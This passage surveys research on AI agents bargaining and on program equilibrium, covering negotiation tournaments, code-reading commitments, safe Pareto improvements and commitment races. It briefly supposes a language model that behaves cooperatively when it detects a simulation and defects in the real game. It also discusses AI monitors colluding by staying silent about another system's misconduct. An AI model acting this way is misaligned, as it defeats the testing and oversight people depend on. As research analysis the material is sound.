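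An analyst can make the Nash bargaining solution fit any of these shares by choosing the bargaining weights afterwards, such as 0.7 for Opus 4.6 and 0.52 for Doubao. Such weights would be more useful if they predicted how the same model does elsewhere, but *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. It reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, each with a private limit on the price. No single weight describes OpenAI's o3, because its share varied with its role and its opponent. It got 77 per cent of the gain as a seller but 47 per cent as a buyer, partly because the seller always named the first price. As a seller, it got 88 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 per cent against itself.

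In the model of alternating offers, bargaining power comes from patience. Liang and Xu tested this by varying the patience stated in the agents' instructions. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it received 40 per cent of the gain, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it received 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in equilibrium. Patience therefore moved the division in the predicted direction, but the agents stayed closer to an even split than the equilibrium. Patience also can't explain why AI models with identical instructions about it divided the gain so differently.

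Opening demands may explain some of the difference. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum, while the other models in the tournament opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close deals, and had the largest share and the highest deal rate. Because limits were private, a high opening may have convinced buyers that o3's minimum was also high.

Pressure of this kind can also push an opponent into a loss. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own minimum price 11.5 per cent of the time. These sales produced no joint gain to share, so o3 gained at GPT-4.1's expense.

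TERMS-Bench offers little support for another possible reason, that stronger models are better at working out what the other side would accept. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the opponent but got a middling 60 per cent of the gain. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its results and those of the best strategy Zhang and colleagues could compute. All 13 models did slightly worse when the opponent's messages contained honest clues.

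Training experiments provide the best evidence that bargaining power can be a learned habit. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but made them reach deals less often. The team then had the models negotiate against GPT-4.1 and rewarded good results. The deal rate recovered, but the models lost some of the extra share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

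General ability is therefore an unreliable guide to how well an agent will bargain. The stronger model won in Project Deal, where both models came from Anthropic, and in matches between two OpenAI models run by Liang and Xu, who did not test Claude. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which made $680 selling to GPT-5.2. But Qwen3-Max, a top model, kept only 27 per cent of the gain as a seller against the top models of OpenAI and Google.

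Nash assumed that bargainers are equally skilled. Delegating to AI agents can break that assumption, even when the people themselves are equally skilled. In the mixed markets of Project Deal, the same person with the same belongings could expect a different price depending on which model they were randomly assigned.

An owner may be able to gain by changing the agent's instructions instead of the model. A firm that needs a contract soon can tell its agent to bargain as if it could wait indefinitely. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, stated patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experimental conditions explained. But the researchers also told each agent, in its instructions, how patient the other side was. In a real market any firm could claim to be patient, and the other side would have little reason to believe it without seeing its agent's instructions.

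## Programs that can read each other's code

If a seller's AI agent were a short program, its owner could prove to a buyer how patient the agent was by showing the code. A rule in that code is a commitment if the buyer sees the program that will run and the owner can't replace it afterwards.

People make conditional commitments too, but they usually need someone else to enforce them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which bind each party only if the other is also bound, and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price. Courts or angry customers enforce such promises, while commitments between two programs need only a computer that runs the programs as written.

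### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to games that people play only once. Each player submits a program that chooses an action for them. A program is also a file, so another program can read its text and base a choice on it. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the underlying idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

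Suppose both developers in the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that plays Careful if the other program's text is identical to its own and Fast otherwise. Both programs then play Careful, and each developer gets 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's program plays Fast, and Column gets 2 by playing Fast or 1 by playing Careful. Neither developer can gain by changing only its own program, so the two programs are a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, and it requires neither a contract nor repeated play.

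Comparing texts also avoids circular reasoning. If two people each promise to be careful provided the other is, their promises don't determine whether either will be careful. A program can check whether two files match without first computing what the other program will do.

Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in other games too. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their actions, randomly or not, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the dilemma that minimum is 2. In one equilibrium, Row always plays Careful and Column tosses a coin between Careful and Fast, which gives Row 2 and Column 3.5 on average. Two programs that always play Fast are also an equilibrium. In chicken the minimum is also 2, so every outcome except the collision qualifies. Readable programs therefore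 make cooperation possible, but the developers still have to bargain over which of the many equilibria to choose.

### Cooperation without identical code

Tennenholtz's program is fragile. If Column's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs play Fast. Two developers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard for rivals who write their software separately.

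Programs could instead look for a mathematical proof that the other will be careful towards them, and play Fast if they find none. When two such programs meet, each seems to need to know the other's decision first. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain an earlier result that both programs do find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. But in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers such proofs hopeless in practice for an arbitrary program written by an opponent. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played at random.

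Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program. With a small probability ε, it plays Careful. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

If both developers submit this program, Row's may simulate Column's, which may simulate Row's, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by playing Careful, and every program further up then copies that choice, so both developers get 3. The chain averages 1/ε runs, or 20 if ε is 0.05.

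Against this program, one that always plays Fast gets 4 with probability ε and 2 the rest of the time:

4ε + 2(1 − ε) = 2 + 2ε

That is 2.1 when ε is 0.05, and it stays below 3 as long as ε is below 0.5. Cheating only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that plays Careful with probability q gets 2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which is highest when q is 1. Oesterheld's program gets 2 − ε against constant Fast play, so a small ε protects it well.

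*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs, so players have much less need to agree on a method in advance. The simulation approach has difficulties with more than two players, and even with two it can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that giving the programs a shared source of randomness solves both problems.

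All of this assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could detect the difference would play Careful in the simulation and Fast in the real game, and get a payoff of 4. Simple code can't do this if it receives the same input both times, but a language model might, by picking up on clues about its situation.

### Agreements that improve every outcome

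In chicken, Row and Column may each expect to win 4 to 2. Both would then reject an agreement to be careful and get 3 each, although at most one of them is right. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement as a way around such disagreements. The principals (the people or companies the agents act for) give their agents instructions that raise the payoffs and leave the strategic problem unchanged, without agreeing on an outcome.

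*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) defines when replacing one game with another is a safe Pareto improvement. Once actions that no sensible player would choose are removed, the new game must match the old one action for action. Each player's new payoffs must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Nobody may be worse off in any outcome, and somebody must be better off in at least one.

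For example, the developers in the game of chicken might also have the option of a joint research project worth 7 in total, which they could divide by paying each other. Neither would join without a contract, because the other could take the results and leave. A developer that expects to win 4 would refuse an even split, which gives each 3.5. But the developers can let their agents play chicken as before, agreeing that the agents' choices only determine what happens next.

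| Agents' choices (Row, Column) | Payoffs in ordinary chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, Careful | 3, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Careful, Fast | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Fast, Careful | 4, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Fast, Fast | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the first three cases, the developers carry out the project and divide the 7 as shown. In the last, they hold a lottery with a four-sevenths chance of carrying out the project and splitting the 7 evenly, and a three-sevenths chance of a real collision. The lottery is worth 2 to each developer.

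Every payoff is now half the old one plus 2, so the best responses are unchanged. The agents should reach the counterpart of whichever equilibrium they would have reached before, and each developer does at least as well there. Neither developer has to reveal or defend its opinion about who would have won.

The agreement keeps a real chance of collision, even though the project is available, because if two Fast choices also led to 3.5 each, Fast would be the better choice whatever the other agent did. The agreement would then amount to the even split that one of the developers had refused.

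Without the joint project, the developers can't achieve a safe Pareto improvement through payments between themselves. Three of the four outcomes already have the highest possible total, 6, so no player could gain in those without another losing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider who is willing to bet. The developers agree that both will be careful, which prevents a collision, and that they will then make payments so that each ends up with what the agents' choices would have brought. If those choices would have collided, each developer gives its 3 to the outsider, who receives 6 in total. In the equilibrium where the agents' choices collide one time in nine, the right to that payment is worth 0.67. Selling it at that price raises each developer's average payoff from 2.67 to 3.

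The weak point is the assumption that agents play equivalent games the same way, which language models may not do. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, a small model changed its choices when letters replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". An agent that plays more boldly when a collision does less harm could leave its owner worse off than before.

The principals also have to choose among several safe improvements. In the example, Row would prefer an agreement that gave it 1 extra in every outcome and Column nothing extra, while Column would prefer the reverse. Both versions match or beat ordinary chicken, so the bargaining problem is smaller, but it remains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and larger, but also tended to make choosing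 among them harder.

### The race to commit first

Reading the other side's code can be a disadvantage in chicken, because a program that plays its best response to whatever it reads will give way to one that always plays Fast. Each developer would therefore like to be the one whose program always plays Fast. But if both commit to Fast before seeing the other's choice, they get 0 each, as any two players in chicken do when both try to lead.

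*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a danger for any agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents want to commit as early as possible, but committing too early can end in disaster. The worry applies especially to AI systems that can modify themselves, because they could bind themselves before learning much about each other.

A program can make stubbornness unprofitable by sometimes refusing to give in. Suppose Row's program plays Careful towards any program that is careful towards it, and answers constant Fast play with Fast 30 per cent of the time. The stubborn program then gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 3 it would have got by being careful. Row gets 1.4 against it instead of 2, a tolerable loss if the policy deters most opponents. Any probability of answering with Fast above one quarter would also make stubbornness unprofitable.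 However, this works only if both sides agree on what counts as giving way. If Column's developer believes that its larger investment entitles it to 4, each program will treat the other as the stubborn one.

Another proposal is to make commitments binding only after a compulsory waiting period. At the end of it, each side would have seen the other's commitment and could confirm or withdraw its own. Someone would have to enforce the delay, and the sides could still race to commit to how they would make this choice.

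Safe Pareto improvements make a collision less harmful. Under the agreement in the table, two stubborn agents get 2 each instead of 0. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds a similar safeguard, called renegotiation, into the programs. If the players' default programs would produce a wasteful outcome, the new programs replace it with one that is better for both. Such improvements would not be possible with a developer that had already committed to rejecting all of them.

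More optimistic writers expect a very capable AI system to see the trap and avoid it. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that such a system could refuse to simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment, so the other's stubbornness could not influence it. An update in April 2025 reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and kept a narrower claim, that a small overlap between the two sides' demands need not escalate. Refusing to simulate the other side first does protect a system against bullying, but two systems that both refuse can still commit to Fast, so better reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

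### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, only theorists wrote programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their names.

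That is impressive, but the predictions were still wrong for roughly one program in eight, and nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader. Predicting how a program treats a cooperator is also easier than predicting how it treats a program that is trying to predict its behavior.

In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, in ten separate runs of ten stages. At each stage, an agent saw the opponent's program from the previous stage, then wrote a program to play a ten-round game. The programs could also read each other's code as they ran. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

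The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not score much better than them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs grew simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. They examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied instead on how the opponent had played.

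The experiment is weak evidence for program equilibrium itself because, with ten rounds per game and ten stages per run, agents could learn to cooperate from experience, much as they could if all code were secret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. The results show that readable code does not by itself lead to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always won.

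Glass used short English documents as strategies instead of programs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided whether the first player shared 60 equally or took it all. The experiment tested nine strategies in all 81 ordered pairings, including each against itself.

| Strategy | Total score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Share only with those who would share with this strategy | 59.1 | 1 |
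| Always share | 48.1 | 8 |
| Always take | 40.4 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78, so the scores don't depend much on the judge. They depend more on how little a player loses by sharing. Payoffs rise with the logarithm of the money, so a player gains about five times as much when another shares with it as it loses when it shares. The mix of strategies also matters, and if everyone else always takes, no strategy does better than taking.

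When two copies of the winning strategy meet, their rules are circular and allow either outcome: both share or both take. The judge chose sharing. Glass acknowledges that this cooperation comes from the judge's disposition, not from the strategies. The judge also applies every document faithfully, so nobody can promise to share and then take. Such faithful application is hard to guarantee outside the experiment.

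### How far deployed models are from readable programs

A deployed language model is a program whose text is available, at least to its developer, but that text is mainly billions of numerical weights, in which almost none of the model's behaviour is visible. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested whether a language model from DeepSeek could read another network's strategy directly from its weights. The model recovered the exact strategy in 62 of 66 attempts, even when the researcher had rearranged the weights to hide their structure. It was much worse at repairs, fixing a planted fault in only 4 of 18 attempts.

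Those networks had 1,218 weights each and followed simple rules for a repeated game. A model with 100 billion weights is about 80 million times as large, and its behavior has no short description to recover. Crayton's result is a reason to think that reading weights is possible in principle, but it is little help in predicting when anyone could do it for a commercial model.

Perhaps nobody has to understand the weights if behaviour depends on them in a known way. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players that are sets of numbers instead of code. Each player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, to a degree γ, on the other player's. Players that start from the midpoint and selfishly adjust their own numbers move towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold. For the developers' prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives a threshold of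 0.5, so each player must respond to the other's number more than half as strongly as to its own. But the model assumes that each player has full access to the other's numbers. When Todorov and colleagues had networks learn this responsiveness from scratch, the networks did not reliably learn it.

Companies also want to keep their weights secret. Even if a company published its weights, a rival would need proof that it was using those weights and had not added secret instructions. Oesterheld's approach requires less disclosure, because one agent could query another without seeing its weights or instructions. The queries would still have to resemble the real decision closely enough that the other model treated both alike.

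Two agents that run on the same model are closer to Tennenholtz's case, and their provider could confirm that the models are the same. But their owners would usually give them different instructions, and a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposite jobs. A more promising approach is for each model to write a short program that acts in its place. The other side can then inspect the program without understanding the model, as in the experiment with Kimi K2. This works only if a platform that both sides trust runs the program unchanged.

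An enforced contract between agents would serve a similar purpose, though the agents would have to trust the enforcer instead of reading each other's code. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate terms before a game begins, and then either a program enforces the terms or another language model interprets them as a judge. *CoopEval* (2026) finds that contracts work well when the models propose the terms, and that one good proposal is often enough to establish cooperation. Cobben and colleagues found only a small benefit from contracts that the researchers had written into the prompt.

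These methods suit small transactions between agents on a shared platform much better than they suit the race between developers. A company's managers decide whether to train a larger model, and no program that a rival could read controls their decision.

A platform operator may not want agents that can read each other's code to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in the dilemma as collusion, for example when an AI system that is supposed to report another's misconduct stays silent. They model programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as the answers to a few queries. In their simulations, more information led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in populations where successful programs spread. An operator would therefore let agents see each other's code if it wants them to trade honestly, but hide it if it uses them to supervise each other.
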